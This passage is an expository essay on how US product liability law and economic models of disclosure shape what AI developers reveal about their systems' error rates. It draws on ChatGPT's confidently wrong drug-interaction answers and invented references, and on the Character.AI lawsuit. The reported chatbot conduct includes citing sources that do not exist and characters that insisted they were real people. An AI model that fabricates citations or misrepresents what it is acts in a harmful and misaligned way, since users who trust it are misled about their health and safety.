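# How product liability law affects what AI developers disclose about uncertainty

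## What counts as candid disclosure, and which legal rules bear on it

US product liability law lets people injured by a product recover money from the company that made or sold it. It is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which judges and legislatures have developed mostly state by state. Since 2024, users of AI systems and the families of users who died have brought product liability claims against AI developers. These claims affect what developers have reason to publish about errors. If a company admits that its model often gets drug interactions wrong, the admission can warn users, but it can also be used as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

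### A wrong answer about two drugs

In a study presented in December 2023, pharmacists at Long Island University asked the free version of OpenAI's ChatGPT whether Paxlovid, a COVID-19 antiviral, interacts with verapamil, a drug for high blood pressure. ChatGPT answered that there were no reported interactions. But Paxlovid contains ritonavir, which slows the body's breakdown of verapamil, so taking both can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure, as the health-law scholars Etkin and Joralemon explain in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (2026).

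Doctors do prescribe Paxlovid and verapamil together, with care. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Paxlovid, the drug's official US label, opens with a boxed warning about interactions. For verapamil, it advises caution, monitoring and perhaps a lower dose. Verapamil's class is the second most commonly reported among the drugs that patients were taking with Paxlovid when they had serious reactions.

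Researchers asked the questions and no patient acted on the answers, but the questions were real ones that the university's drug information service had received over 16 months. *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (PR Newswire, 2023), from the pharmacists' professional association, reports that the team judged only 10 of ChatGPT's 39 answers satisfactory. Eight answers came with references, and all eight included references that did not exist. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a later audit, which put questions on cancer, vaccines and other health topics to five chatbots in February 2025 and found about half the answers inaccurate or incomplete. Developers have since replaced the models in both tests, so neither error rate is a guide to the chatbots of late 2026. The tests matter here because of the form of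 the mistake, which is a false statement made in a confident tone to someone with no means of checking it.

People act on such statements. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults that Etkin and Joralemon cite, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medications because of what they read. In an experiment they also cite, lay readers could not reliably tell low-accuracy AI answers from doctors' answers and trusted the two about equally.

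### Where a developer can be candid

Uncertainty disclosure means telling users, professionals or the public where a system fails, how often, and what nobody yet knows about it. A developer can do this in three places.

The most public form of disclosure is what the developer writes about the model in the terms of service, the marketing and the model card, which describes the model's training, tests, intended uses and limits. KSL's *ChatGPT struggles to answer medical questions, new research finds* reports that when CNN asked OpenAI about the pharmacists' test, a spokesperson pointed to the company's usage policies, where OpenAI had written that its models "are not fine-tuned to provide medical information".

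The model's own answers also matter, because they are often all that a user reads before deciding what to do. The developer does not write each answer, but it shapes their tone and hedging through training. Sara Grossman, one of the pharmacists, told CNN that the polished phrasing itself encouraged confidence in the tool.

The last category is internal records, which include test results, incident reports, and memos in which employees raise concerns. Outsiders see these only if the company publishes them, someone leaks them, or a lawsuit forces the company to produce them. Candor here means running the tests in the first place and recording the results plainly.

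A company can be frank in one of these places and misleading in another. In 2023, OpenAI's policy made only modest claims about medicine, but a patient who never opened it saw only ChatGPT's fluent answers to medical questions.

OpenAI's caution was a boilerplate warning, meaning a general one attached to everything. It applied equally to the 10 good answers and the 29 bad ones, so readers couldn't use it to tell them apart. A statement is calibrated if its expressed confidence matches how often such statements turn out right. If a calibrated model marks a hundred answers as 80% certain, about eighty should be correct.

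Stated confidence has to be calibrated on average, but it also has to vary from answer to answer and be lower where the errors are. Suppose OpenAI had told every user that roughly one in four answers to questions like the pharmacists' was satisfactory. That would have been accurate and far more informative than a reminder to see a doctor, but a person who received the verapamil answer still could not have known whether it was one of the ten satisfactory ones.

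Sometimes the right response is to say that no answer exists. The pharmacists also asked how to convert a spinal dose of baclofen, a drug for muscle spasms, into an oral one. They could find no scientifically established ratio. ChatGPT gave one anyway, credited it to two medical organizations that had issued no such guidance, and mixed up the units in its worked example, a 1,000-fold error. The Paxlovid label, by contrast, names the drugs, gives the mechanism and the precaution, and notes that its list of interactions is not complete.

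### Negligence, strict liability and malpractice

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff (the person suing) has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused the injury by failing to meet it. What the defendant knew or could have foreseen is central.

Strict liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, whether or not the maker was careless. In principle the plaintiff need not prove that the maker knew of the defect. Lawyers sort defects into three kinds:

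- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a contaminated batch of tablets. It is an awkward fit for software, where every copy is normally the same.
- A design defect is present in every copy. The usual argument is that a safer design was feasible: a chatbot, say, that checks drug pairs against an interaction database before it answers.
- A warning defect is a failure to disclose foreseeable risks adequately. The claim built on it is called failure to warn, and plaintiffs can bring it in negligence as well as in strict liability.

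Design claims against AI developers face a distinct difficulty because no programmer wrote the sentence about verapamil. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that it is hard to tie a particular output to a particular design choice and then show what the alternative would have been.

A defendant that knew of a risk may also owe more if it loses, because a court can award punitive damages, which are meant to punish, on top of compensation. The lawyer Gary Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, lists as typical cases a defendant that knew of a danger and failed to warn, and one that knew of an increased risk and failed to do adequate safety studies. On that account, a company that already suspects a problem does not protect itself from punitive damages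 by declining to investigate.

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. Courts judge it against the profession's standard of care, the conduct expected of a reasonably competent member in the circumstances. If a doctor had prescribed Paxlovid to a patient on verapamil without considering the combination, a court would compare that with what a competent colleague would have done. A doctor who took proper care and was still wrong would not be liable. It is an open question whether anything like this standard can apply to a chatbot, which holds no license.

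All of these claims follow the same basic procedure. A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened and which legal claims follow. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, and the judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, amount to a plausible claim. If the case continues, it moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents and witnesses testify under oath. Either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the important facts are not in real dispute. Any remaining claims go to trial, often before a jury, and the loser can appeal, though most cases settle at some point in this process. The motion to dismiss is especially important for an AI developer because losing it can give the other side access to the company's test results and incident reports.

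### Product, service or speech

Strict liability covers products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* quotes the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that many courts follow, which excludes services "even when provided commercially". Someone injured by a service must generally prove carelessness. The plaintiff faces a bigger obstacle if a court treats a chatbot's output as speech, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits liability for expression and may end the case.

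Courts in older cases disagreed about what counts as a product. Some refused to treat the content of a violent video game, or of *Dungeons & Dragons* books, as a product. But a Florida court held that the Lyft app was a product in a suit by a person hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. Courts have also split over social media. One found Facebook more like a service, while another considered the platforms feature by feature.

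Plaintiffs can use a developer's own descriptions against it in the dispute over whether an AI system is a product or a service. In California's coordinated ChatGPT cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review. But in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff relies on OpenAI's own description of ChatGPT as a product, as Rinkerman recounts.

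### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on the question came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. Setzer spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional and real people, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on the language model LaMDA.

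Garcia's case involved all three places of disclosure. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that the app carried a small notice saying that everything its characters say is made up, and that Garcia called the notice ineffective. She alleged that many characters contradicted it by insisting, when asked, that they were real people. She also alleged that internal reports at Google had identified dangers in LaMDA, which Google had declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies.

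In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment could proceed, as could the claims against Google as a component maker and as an accomplice. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of alleged defects included the lack of an age check and the characters' humanlike mannerisms.

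It is far from clear which side of that line the Paxlovid answer would fall on. The harm would come from a false sentence, which looks like information, so a plaintiff would have to target a feature instead, perhaps that OpenAI built ChatGPT to sound equally sure whether or not it had grounds. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line illusory because nobody can discuss such an app's defects without discussing what it does. His objection is strong for claims about overconfident answers, where the alleged defect is the manner of expression.

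Under Florida law as Judge Conway described it in her order, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the warning or already knew the risk. A company that has informed its users well therefore has a defense. Garcia overcame this defense for now by alleging that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers. But a company's own knowledge can count against it. The judge relied on the defendants' alleged awareness of the risks in finding that they owed a duty of care, and she held that the allegations about Google's internal research, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. Some of that research was public. The concern she quoted, that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text", goes back to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper from 2021. Goldman objects that the judge could not yet consider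 what either company had done since then to fix the problem, and that such evidence might have changed the result later.

She let the companies invoke their users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because they had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, since stringing words together is speech. She also did not decide whether disclaimers in terms of service protect a developer, although Etkin and Joralemon write that the product ruling stood despite them.

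No higher court reviewed Judge Conway's order. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when it loses a motion to dismiss, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by the free-speech group FIRE, and in July 2025 the judge refused to certify an early appeal. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this suit and several others. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the matter, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other courts may find her order persuasive, but it does not bind them, and no jury decided whether the notice on the app was adequate.

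A developer thus decides how much to find out about its system's errors and how much of that to disclose. Each decision changes its expected cost, which is roughly the chance of losing a lawsuit times the sum at stake, plus the expense of the defense. Whether knowing or disclosing more raises or lowers that cost may differ between failure to warn, the learned-intermediary rule (under which a drug maker may warn the doctor instead of the patient), and professional malpractice.

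## When a firm gains by revealing a risk, hiding it or not looking for it

A company that publishes its product's error rate may lose customers even if nobody sues. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) used an economic model to study whether firms that must disclose everything they learn will choose to learn less. Firms in the model first decide whether to investigate a risk and then whether to reveal it.

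### Who knows what

Each firm in the model makes a different product that may harm its buyers. Firms and buyers both know how risks are spread across products in general, but a firm doesn't know how dangerous its own product is unless it pays for a test that reveals the expected harm. The test costs some firms more than others. A firm that has tested can prove the result to buyers, for instance by having an independent body attest to it.

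Buyers can't see how risky a product is, what testing it would cost, or whether the firm tested it, so when a firm discloses nothing, they have to guess why. If disclosure is mandatory, a silent firm can't have tested, so buyers assume the risk is average. If disclosure is voluntary, a silent firm may not have tested, or it may have tested and hidden a bad result, so buyers assume the risk is worse than average.

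Polinsky and Shavell begin with firms that are not liable for the harm they cause. A firm earns profit π(h) when buyers expect harm h, and E(h) is the average harm across products. Under mandatory disclosure, the gain from testing is the average of π(h), minus π(E(h)). Under voluntary disclosure, buyers infer harm s from a firm's silence. The firm therefore reveals any result below s, which gains it π(h) − π(s). It stays silent about other results and gains nothing from them.

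A firm always gains more from testing when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, for two reasons. A firm that tests can withhold a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test earns less than it would under a mandate, because buyers suspect it of hiding a bad result. Some firms that would pay for a test if they could keep the result private will therefore skip it if they must publish. Polinsky and Shavell note that liability for nondisclosure can discourage research in the same way as a disclosure statute.

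A firm that knows its product is risky can stay silent because buyers can't distinguish it from firms that don't know their own risk. If every firm knew its risk, an older argument from the economist Sanford Grossman predicts that silence wouldn't last. The safest of the silent firms would disclose its risk to distinguish itself from the others, then the next safest would, until only the riskiest was left. Silence therefore protects a firm only while buyers find it plausible that the firm hasn't investigated its risk, so a large AI developer known for extensive testing is less protected than a start-up.

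Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything firms know about a product's risks. Voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more, so buyers get more good news, but it lets firms hide bad news. Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple condition for when each is better. Mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if a regulator could dictate the right amount of testing, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

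### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented. A product is worth 100 to each buyer and costs nothing to make. It causes a harm of 1,000 to either 1% or 5% of buyers, and the two rates are equally likely. The expected harm per buyer is therefore 10 at the low rate, 50 at the high rate, and 30 if nobody knows the rate. Without liability, buyers pay 90 if they know the risk is low, 50 if they know it is high, and 70 if nobody knows.

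The table shows what the firm keeps per buyer, after any damages but before the cost of the test.

| Rule | Tests, low risk | Tests, high risk | Doesn't test | Average gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, firm must reveal bad news | 90 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| No liability, firm may withhold it, buyers trust silence | 90 | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| No liability, firm may withhold it, buyers suspect silence | 90 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 13.3 |
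| Strict liability with full compensation | 90 | 50 | 70 | 0 |

In the first row, good news adds 20 and bad news takes away 20, so the firm won't pay anything for a test. In the second, the firm still gains 20 from good news but hides bad news, so it will pay up to 10 for the test.

The third row depends on how many firms test. Suppose testing costs half of them 5 per buyer and the other half 30. Out of every four firms, two don't test, one tests and gets good news, and one tests and gets bad news. The firm with good news announces it. The other three stay silent, and their products are worth 70, 70 and 50 to buyers, or 63.3 on average. A test is then worth 13.3 per buyer to a firm, so the firms that can test for 5 keep testing and the others still don't. If every firm could test for 5, all of them would. Buyers would then read silence as bad news and pay only 50 for a silent firm's product,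 as Grossman predicted.

The extra testing in this example is a waste because everyone buys the product whatever the risk, so the information only moves money between firms. Information is useful only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose the product costs 60 to make. A firm that must reveal a high risk can sell for only 50, so it stops selling. With testing, the firm's profit is either 30 or zero, which averages 15, compared with 10 without testing. The firm therefore gains 5 from testing even if it must reveal the results. Society gains the same 5 because nobody makes a product that does more harm than good.

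The firm's gain equals society's gain here because all buyers are alike and the firm captures the whole benefit. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in a working-paper version of their article, note that mandatory disclosure was always superior in an earlier model of Shavell's that used a similar assumption. In their own model, buyers value the product differently, so the firm can't capture the whole benefit. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Firms then test too little, and letting them hide bad news is a crude way to increase their incentive to test.

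### What liability changes

Under the model's negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care in making the product. Firms respond by taking exactly the care that courts require, so they never pay. Buyers bear the harm, as they do when firms have no liability, so all the model's results for no liability also hold here. Polinsky and Shavell specify that this rule covers negligence in manufacture, not in failing to disclose. A negligence claim for failure to warn penalizes silence directly, so it is closer to their disclosure mandate.

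Under strict liability the model's buyers expect full compensation, so they pay 100 whatever they know about the risk. The firm expects to pay damages of 10 or 50, which leaves it the amounts in the last row of the table. Its income is the same whether it reveals the high risk or conceals it. Polinsky and Shavell describe such firms as indifferent about revealing information, and they find voluntary and mandatory disclosure equivalent under this rule.

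A firm under strict liability still has a reason to test. If its product costs 60 to make, it gains 5 by learning when to stop selling, whether or not it publishes the result.

The indifference disappears if buyers can protect themselves. This matters a great deal for chatbots, because a user who knows where a system fails can check those answers. Suppose buyers can avoid the harm entirely with precautions that take 35 worth of effort, and a buyer who knew the risk was high but took no precautions can't recover damages. The precautions are worthwhile if the risk is known to be 5%, but not if it is 1% or unknown. A firm that conceals a high risk collects 100 and pays 50 in damages. If it reveals the risk, buyers pay only 65, but it owes no damages and is 15 better off. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that strict liability combined with this defense gives firms a reason to disclose even bad news.

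### Harms that nobody compensates

Of these assumptions, full compensation fits AI worst. Many people who act on a wrong answer will never connect it with their injury, and others will settle for part of their loss or lose in court because the output is treated as speech. Suppose injured buyers in the illustration recover only 600 of their 1,000 loss. Buyers who know the risk is high pay 80, and the firm keeps 50 after damages. Buyers who don't know pay 88, and the firm keeps 58. Concealment therefore earns the firm 8 per buyer, compared with 20 under no liability. The gain from hiding the risk shrinks in proportion to the share of harm the firm pays for, and reaches zero only when the firm pays for all of it.

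Daughety and Reinganum, in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, include uncompensated loss in their model. The firm knows whether its product's safety is high or low. It can either pay to have that safety verified and disclosed, or let buyers infer it from the price. The firm's cost per unit is kθ + γ(1 − θ), where θ is the chance that the product does no harm, k is the extra manufacturing cost of safety, and γ is what the firm pays when harm occurs.

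If liability is light (γ is smaller than k), safe products cost more to supply. The safe firm can then signal its safety with a high price, which reduces its sales. An unsafe firm won't copy that price because it earns more on each sale, so it would lose more by selling less. If liability is heavy, unsafe products cost more to supply, and the safe firm signals with a low price. Unsafe firms don't pay to disclose in either case.

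This gives a different reason for regulating disclosure. Under light liability, safe firms disclose too rarely because they ignore what buyers would gain from lower prices and larger sales. A mandate can help, particularly if most products are safe and verification is moderately expensive. The mandate also gives firms a reason to invest in safety, which may be unprofitable if they can prove safety only by overpricing the product. Under heavy liability, disclosure lets the safe firm raise its price again, which leaves buyers worse off. Daughety and Reinganum add that releasing a firm from liability once it discloses would change their results little. If the release saved litigation costs and disclosure was cheap, even an unsafe firm might disclose.

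Users can learn little about the risks of AI from its price, because many people use chatbots for free and subscribers pay the same fee whether they ask about recipes or drug interactions. They therefore have to rely on what the developer tells them.

### Trusting users and changing products

Both models assume that most buyers are suspicious when a firm discloses nothing. Daughety and Reinganum also consider a small group of naive optimists, who believe a product is safe until someone tells them otherwise. These buyers raise the profits of both safe and unsafe firms and weaken the incentive to disclose.

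AI users may be closer to the optimists, since lay readers readily trusted inaccurate AI answers in the experiment that Etkin and Joralemon cite. If every buyer in the illustration assumes a 1% risk, an untested product sells for 90. A good test result wouldn't raise that price, so the firm gains nothing by testing, even if it may hide the result. If it must publish the result, testing lowers the average price from 90 to 70, and the firm would pay to avoid finding out. A disclosure mandate without a duty to test therefore discourages research most where users are most overconfident. Under strict liability with full compensation, users' mistakes about the risk don't matter, because the firm pays for the harm either way.

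In these models, risk is also a fixed quantity that the firm measures once, before sale. AI developers replace their systems every few months, so test results go out of date quickly, which makes each test less valuable. But a developer can also repair a system that people are already using. Suppose a firm that discovers a 5% risk can reduce it to 1% by spending 10 per buyer. It then sells at 90 and keeps 80, more than the 70 it would get by hiding the problem. Testing is worth 15 with or without a mandate, so testing and disclosure no longer conflict. If the repair costs 30, the firm keeps only 60, so it will stay silent if it is free to do so and buyers trust it.

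AI developers need to find errors to build a better product, which is probably the strongest reason to doubt that disclosure duties would stop their research. This reason applies less to errors that are expensive to fix, or whose correction would make the product less attractive. Users might, for example, like a chatbot less if it often admitted ignorance.

### Choosing not to know

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, bad news hurts a firm by putting off buyers. Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) describes how it can also hurt a firm in court. The paper is about chemicals and other products whose harms, such as cancer, may appear decades after exposure. To win damages, a plaintiff must show that the product more likely than not caused the illness, which takes scientific studies that individual plaintiffs can seldom afford. The manufacturer is much better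 placed to do this research because it knows the product's composition, which may be a trade secret, and hears about complaints. Yet more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research.

Wagner argues that the law gives manufacturers "immunity for ignorance". If nobody has studied a product, the plaintiff can't prove causation and the case fails. A manufacturer that tests its product may produce the evidence plaintiffs lack. Some states protect companies whose research was state of the art, but plaintiffs usually choose where to sue, so a company can't count on being sued in one of them. A company whose research falls slightly short of that standard can also lose the protection, and plaintiffs can still use its adverse findings in court.

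Even under strict liability, a firm that never tests may pay nothing, because the plaintiff must still prove causation. Wagner criticized earlier work by Shavell for assuming that plaintiffs had sources of information other than the firm.

Wagner limits her argument to harms that are slow to appear and have many possible causes. Suppose someone takes Paxlovid with verapamil on ChatGPT's advice and their blood pressure collapses. They don't need a new study, because the drug label lists the interaction and the chat log records the advice, so the developer gains little by not having tested. A family that blames a suicide on months of conversation with a chatbot is more like Wagner's plaintiffs. Evidence on how the chatbot affects vulnerable users in general would help them, and the developer holds most of the data.

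Ignorance of a product's risks never fully protected firms from liability, even chemical makers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), in a draft for its members, leaves the burden of proving causation on the plaintiff but reports that most courts don't require epidemiology, the statistical study of disease in populations, in every case. Wagner herself describes juries that punished firms for poor testing even though the evidence of causation was weak. In one suit over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, jurors spent more time on the manufacturer's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence. They awarded $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, which the judge later halved.

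Her remedy was to make the burden of proof depend on the testing. If a manufacturer had skipped basic tests, the court would presume that its product caused the plaintiff's illness, as long as the plaintiff had been exposed to it and a link was plausible. The manufacturer could try to prove otherwise. If it had done the basic tests, the plaintiff would have to prove causation as usual. A manufacturer that had done comprehensive tests, found a low risk and published the results would be immune even if later research proved the product harmful. Wagner admits that a company with one worrying preliminary result would have little legal reason to investigate further, because the plaintiff would still have to prove causation.

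### Later proposals and replies

Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004) extends the argument to environmental regulation, where companies that volunteer bad news can expect fines and new restrictions. It proposes penalties for concealing health information, standard reporting requirements and more public money for research. Lin's *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (2010) also describes the failure to test as a rational response to incentives, and suggests public nuisance suits to compel testing.

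Lahav (2020) argues in *The Knowledge Remedy* that courts should order defendants found to have engaged in misconduct to pay for independent studies. Her main example is DuPont, which had contaminated drinking water with C8, a chemical used to make Teflon. A trial court ordered the company to pay for residents' blood tests, but an appeals court reversed the order, ruling that it improperly shifted legal costs. DuPont later agreed in a settlement to fund a $107 million community study, which gathered blood samples and information from about 69,000 people. If independent scientists found a probable link between C8 and a disease, the company would concede that C8 could cause it, and if they found none, residents would give up their claims. The scientists found probable links to some diseases, and about 3,500 personal injury suits followed.

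John Goldberg, reviewing the article for Jotwell, objected that a remedy normally follows a proven wrong, whereas Lahav's plaintiffs need the study because they can't yet prove one. He thinks she is really proposing a new right. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* (2020) disputes that plaintiffs can't afford research, noting that they and their lawyers have funded studies and that researchers can search national health databases fairly cheaply. That reply is stronger for a chatbot's error rate than for its effects on users. The Long Island pharmacists could measure ChatGPT's accuracy with a free account, but only a developer can readily track what happens across millions of conversations. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, builds on Lahav's idea, arguing that tort law should require corporations to disclose what they know and investigate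 what they have deliberately left unknown.

*Scientific Uncertainty and Causation in Tort Law* (Geistfeld, 2001) is the most direct reply to the 1997 article. Geistfeld agrees that manufacturers have too little reason to pay for research but doesn't think this justifies a special rule on causation. He writes that strict liability for unforeseeable risks would give the best incentive, but that liability has deliberately been limited to foreseeable ones. He also thinks that plaintiffs who frame the claim correctly need less science than Wagner supposes, because a company can owe its customers a warning about an unconfirmed risk. A plaintiff may need epidemiology to show that a company should have warned that its product causes cancer, but animal studies and other inconclusive evidence can be enough to show that it should have warned that the product might cause cancer. The plaintiff must still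 connect the product to the injury when the court sets damages, but Geistfeld argues that existing doctrine already relaxes the proof required at that stage.

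## Failure to warn: the duty and the warnings it produces

Geistfeld writes that a company can owe its customers a warning about an unconfirmed risk. The legal claim for breaching that duty is called failure to warn, and it bears directly on disclosure because it concerns what the company didn't tell its customers. Under section 2(c) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the American Law Institute's summary of the law on defective products, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out made it "not reasonably safe".

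The plaintiff has to prove that the maker knew or should have known of the risk, that it gave no adequate warning, and that an adequate one would have prevented the injury. A maker generally doesn't have to warn of obvious dangers.

### What the maker knew or should have known

Suppose an AI company's tests show that its chatbot misses one dangerous drug interaction in five, and the company tells nobody. The chatbot then assures a user that Paxlovid and verapamil are safe together, and the user collapses. In court, the test report would prove that the company knew of the risk, and the company couldn't argue that it had warned the user. If it had told users how often the chatbot got drug combinations wrong, some would have asked a pharmacist, and the company would have had a defense against claims from those who didn't.

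A company can't escape a failure-to-warn claim just by skipping testing. According to the Restatement's official comments, a seller must do reasonable testing before it markets a product, and courts treat it as knowing what that testing would have revealed. The "should have known" standard is meant to prevent firms from avoiding disclosure by staying ignorant, as they could under the disclosure mandate in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

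They work only if the plaintiff can show what the missing test would have found. So Wagner's problem remains for a chatbot's effects on vulnerable users, but it is much smaller for the chatbot's error rate.

California, where most of the ChatGPT cases are pending, has its own version of the rule. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the state's supreme court held that even strict liability for failure to warn covers only risks that the maker knew of or could have known of from the best science of the time. But the court added that, under strict liability, it doesn't matter whether the maker's reasons for omitting a warning were sensible. A company facing a negligence claim can argue that a risk was too remote to deserve space on the label. It has much less room to argue this under strict liability in California, so it has more reason to warn about remote risks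 too.

### Whether the warning was adequate and would have helped

Under the Restatement's comments, courts assess a warning by its content, how easy it is to understand, how forcefully it describes the danger, and who the expected users are, but there is no formula for adequacy. A maker that gave a warning can therefore still lose if the warning was vague or hard to find. Juries usually decide whether a warning was adequate, and by then the plaintiff's lawyer can write the warning that would have prevented the accident. According to the comments, being able to imagine a better warning afterward doesn't prove the original was inadequate.

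The plaintiff must also show that a better warning would have changed what somebody did. That is hard to prove, especially if the injured person has died, so courts in many states presume that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning. The maker then has to produce evidence that this user would have ignored it. New Jersey's supreme court adopted this "heeding presumption" in *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* (1993), another asbestos case. It based the rule largely on a policy of encouraging makers to warn, not on evidence that people follow warnings. California has not generally adopted the presumption.

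Makers don't have to warn about obvious dangers because users wouldn't learn anything new from the warning. The Restatement's comments add that people who see warnings about things they already know may stop reading other warnings.

*Liriano v. Hobart* (1999) suggests that an AI developer could have a duty to warn users even if everyone knows by now that chatbots make mistakes. A 17-year-old grocery worker had caught his hand in a meat grinder after his employer removed its safety guard. Judge Guido Calabresi, writing for a federal appeals court in New York, accepted that most people know meat grinders are dangerous. But he reasoned that people can also learn from a warning that there is a safer way to do the job, and a worker might not know that grinders come with guards. Similarly, a person may know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing that a particular one is unreliable on drug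 interactions and that a free interaction checker would do better.

### Warnings after the sale

Some risks come to light only after people are using a product. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller may have to warn them if a reasonable seller would. The section sets four conditions:

- the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people to warn, and can assume they don't know of the risk;
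- it can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Not every state recognizes this duty, and the conditions often excuse the maker of a physical product. A company that sold a power saw 20 years ago may not know who owns it now. A chatbot developer has its users' account details and can show them a message the next time they log in. It can also learn about new risks from conversations as they happen. The practical limits in section 10 would rarely excuse it from warning users, except those who have no account or reach the model through another company's app.

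The comments to section 10 do not require most sellers to keep looking for problems after the sale. Courts have traditionally put that duty on the makers of prescription drugs and medical devices. A developer that chose not to study its users' conversations could argue that it is more like the maker of the saw. The argument would be weak for a company that already analyzes conversations to improve its product.

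### Why an extra warning looks free

In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned her friend. Maryland's highest court restored the friend's jury verdict against Fabergé, the cologne's maker. The court reasoned that Fabergé had to foresee only that its flammable cologne might somehow come near a flame, not this particular accident. It also observed that warning of a hidden danger usually costs no more than some extra printing on the label.

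If a warning costs a company only the printing, the company has reason to warn about everything. Omitting a warning may lose it a lawsuit, while adding an unnecessary one gives readers more text to get through. Someone who misses the crucial warning among fifty others can sue over how the company presented it, but that case is harder to win than one in which the warning is missing.

*Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988) is the best-known decision to consider the effort that warnings demand of readers. A construction worker was severely burned when propane escaped from cylinders near a heater. The cylinders carried a warning that the gas was flammable, but he argued that the supplier should have said much more about how it could escape and ignite. The jury found for him, the trial judge set the verdict aside, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the judge. Judge Stephen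 Williams wrote that in hindsight a warning tailored to the accident always seems to have almost no drawbacks. He said the main drawback is the time and effort readers need to take in the message, and that each added item "dilutes the punch of every other item".

*Doctrinal Collapse in Products Liability* (1990), by James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, extends this criticism to the whole failure-to-warn claim, which its subtitle calls an "empty shell". A plaintiff who attacks a product's design has to propose a better one, whose cost and effectiveness engineers can estimate, but a plaintiff who attacks a warning only has to propose another sentence. Courts are supposed to weigh the warning's benefit against its cost, but if they treat the cost as zero there is nothing to weigh. Requiring proof of causation does little to limit these claims either, because the jury usually has only the plaintiff's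 word, or a presumption, that the sentence would have helped. Henderson and Twerski wanted judges to reject more weak claims themselves instead of leaving them to juries. The American Law Institute later chose both men to draft the 1998 Restatement, which helps explain why its comments on obvious dangers and hindsight are so close to their critique.

Howard Latin accepted their premise that people can absorb only a few warnings, but drew a different conclusion. In *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994), he argued that if even well-written warnings often fail, courts should demand safer designs and stop excusing dangerous products just because they carry a warning. The Restatement's comments partly support his view, since they provide that a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. Michael Jacobs, in *Toward a Process-Based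 Approach to Failure-to-Warn Law* (1992), proposed that courts examine how a company arrived at its warning instead of judging the wording. A company that had gathered accident data and tested its warnings on users would have some protection if it left something out.

Henderson and Twerski's case rests mainly on legal reasoning, and neither they nor Judge Williams measured how much an extra warning distracts readers from the others. Drug labels offer better evidence of whether warnings pile up in practice. But AI developers do have the incentive to add warnings that Henderson and Twerski identified, because a general notice under every answer costs nothing to add and covers every error the model could make.

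### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The largest test of these rules for AI is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. Most concern suicides or mental health crises that followed long conversations with the chatbot. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated twelve of the lawsuits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). The lawyers who requested coordination started with eight cases, all of which they said alleged failure to warn.

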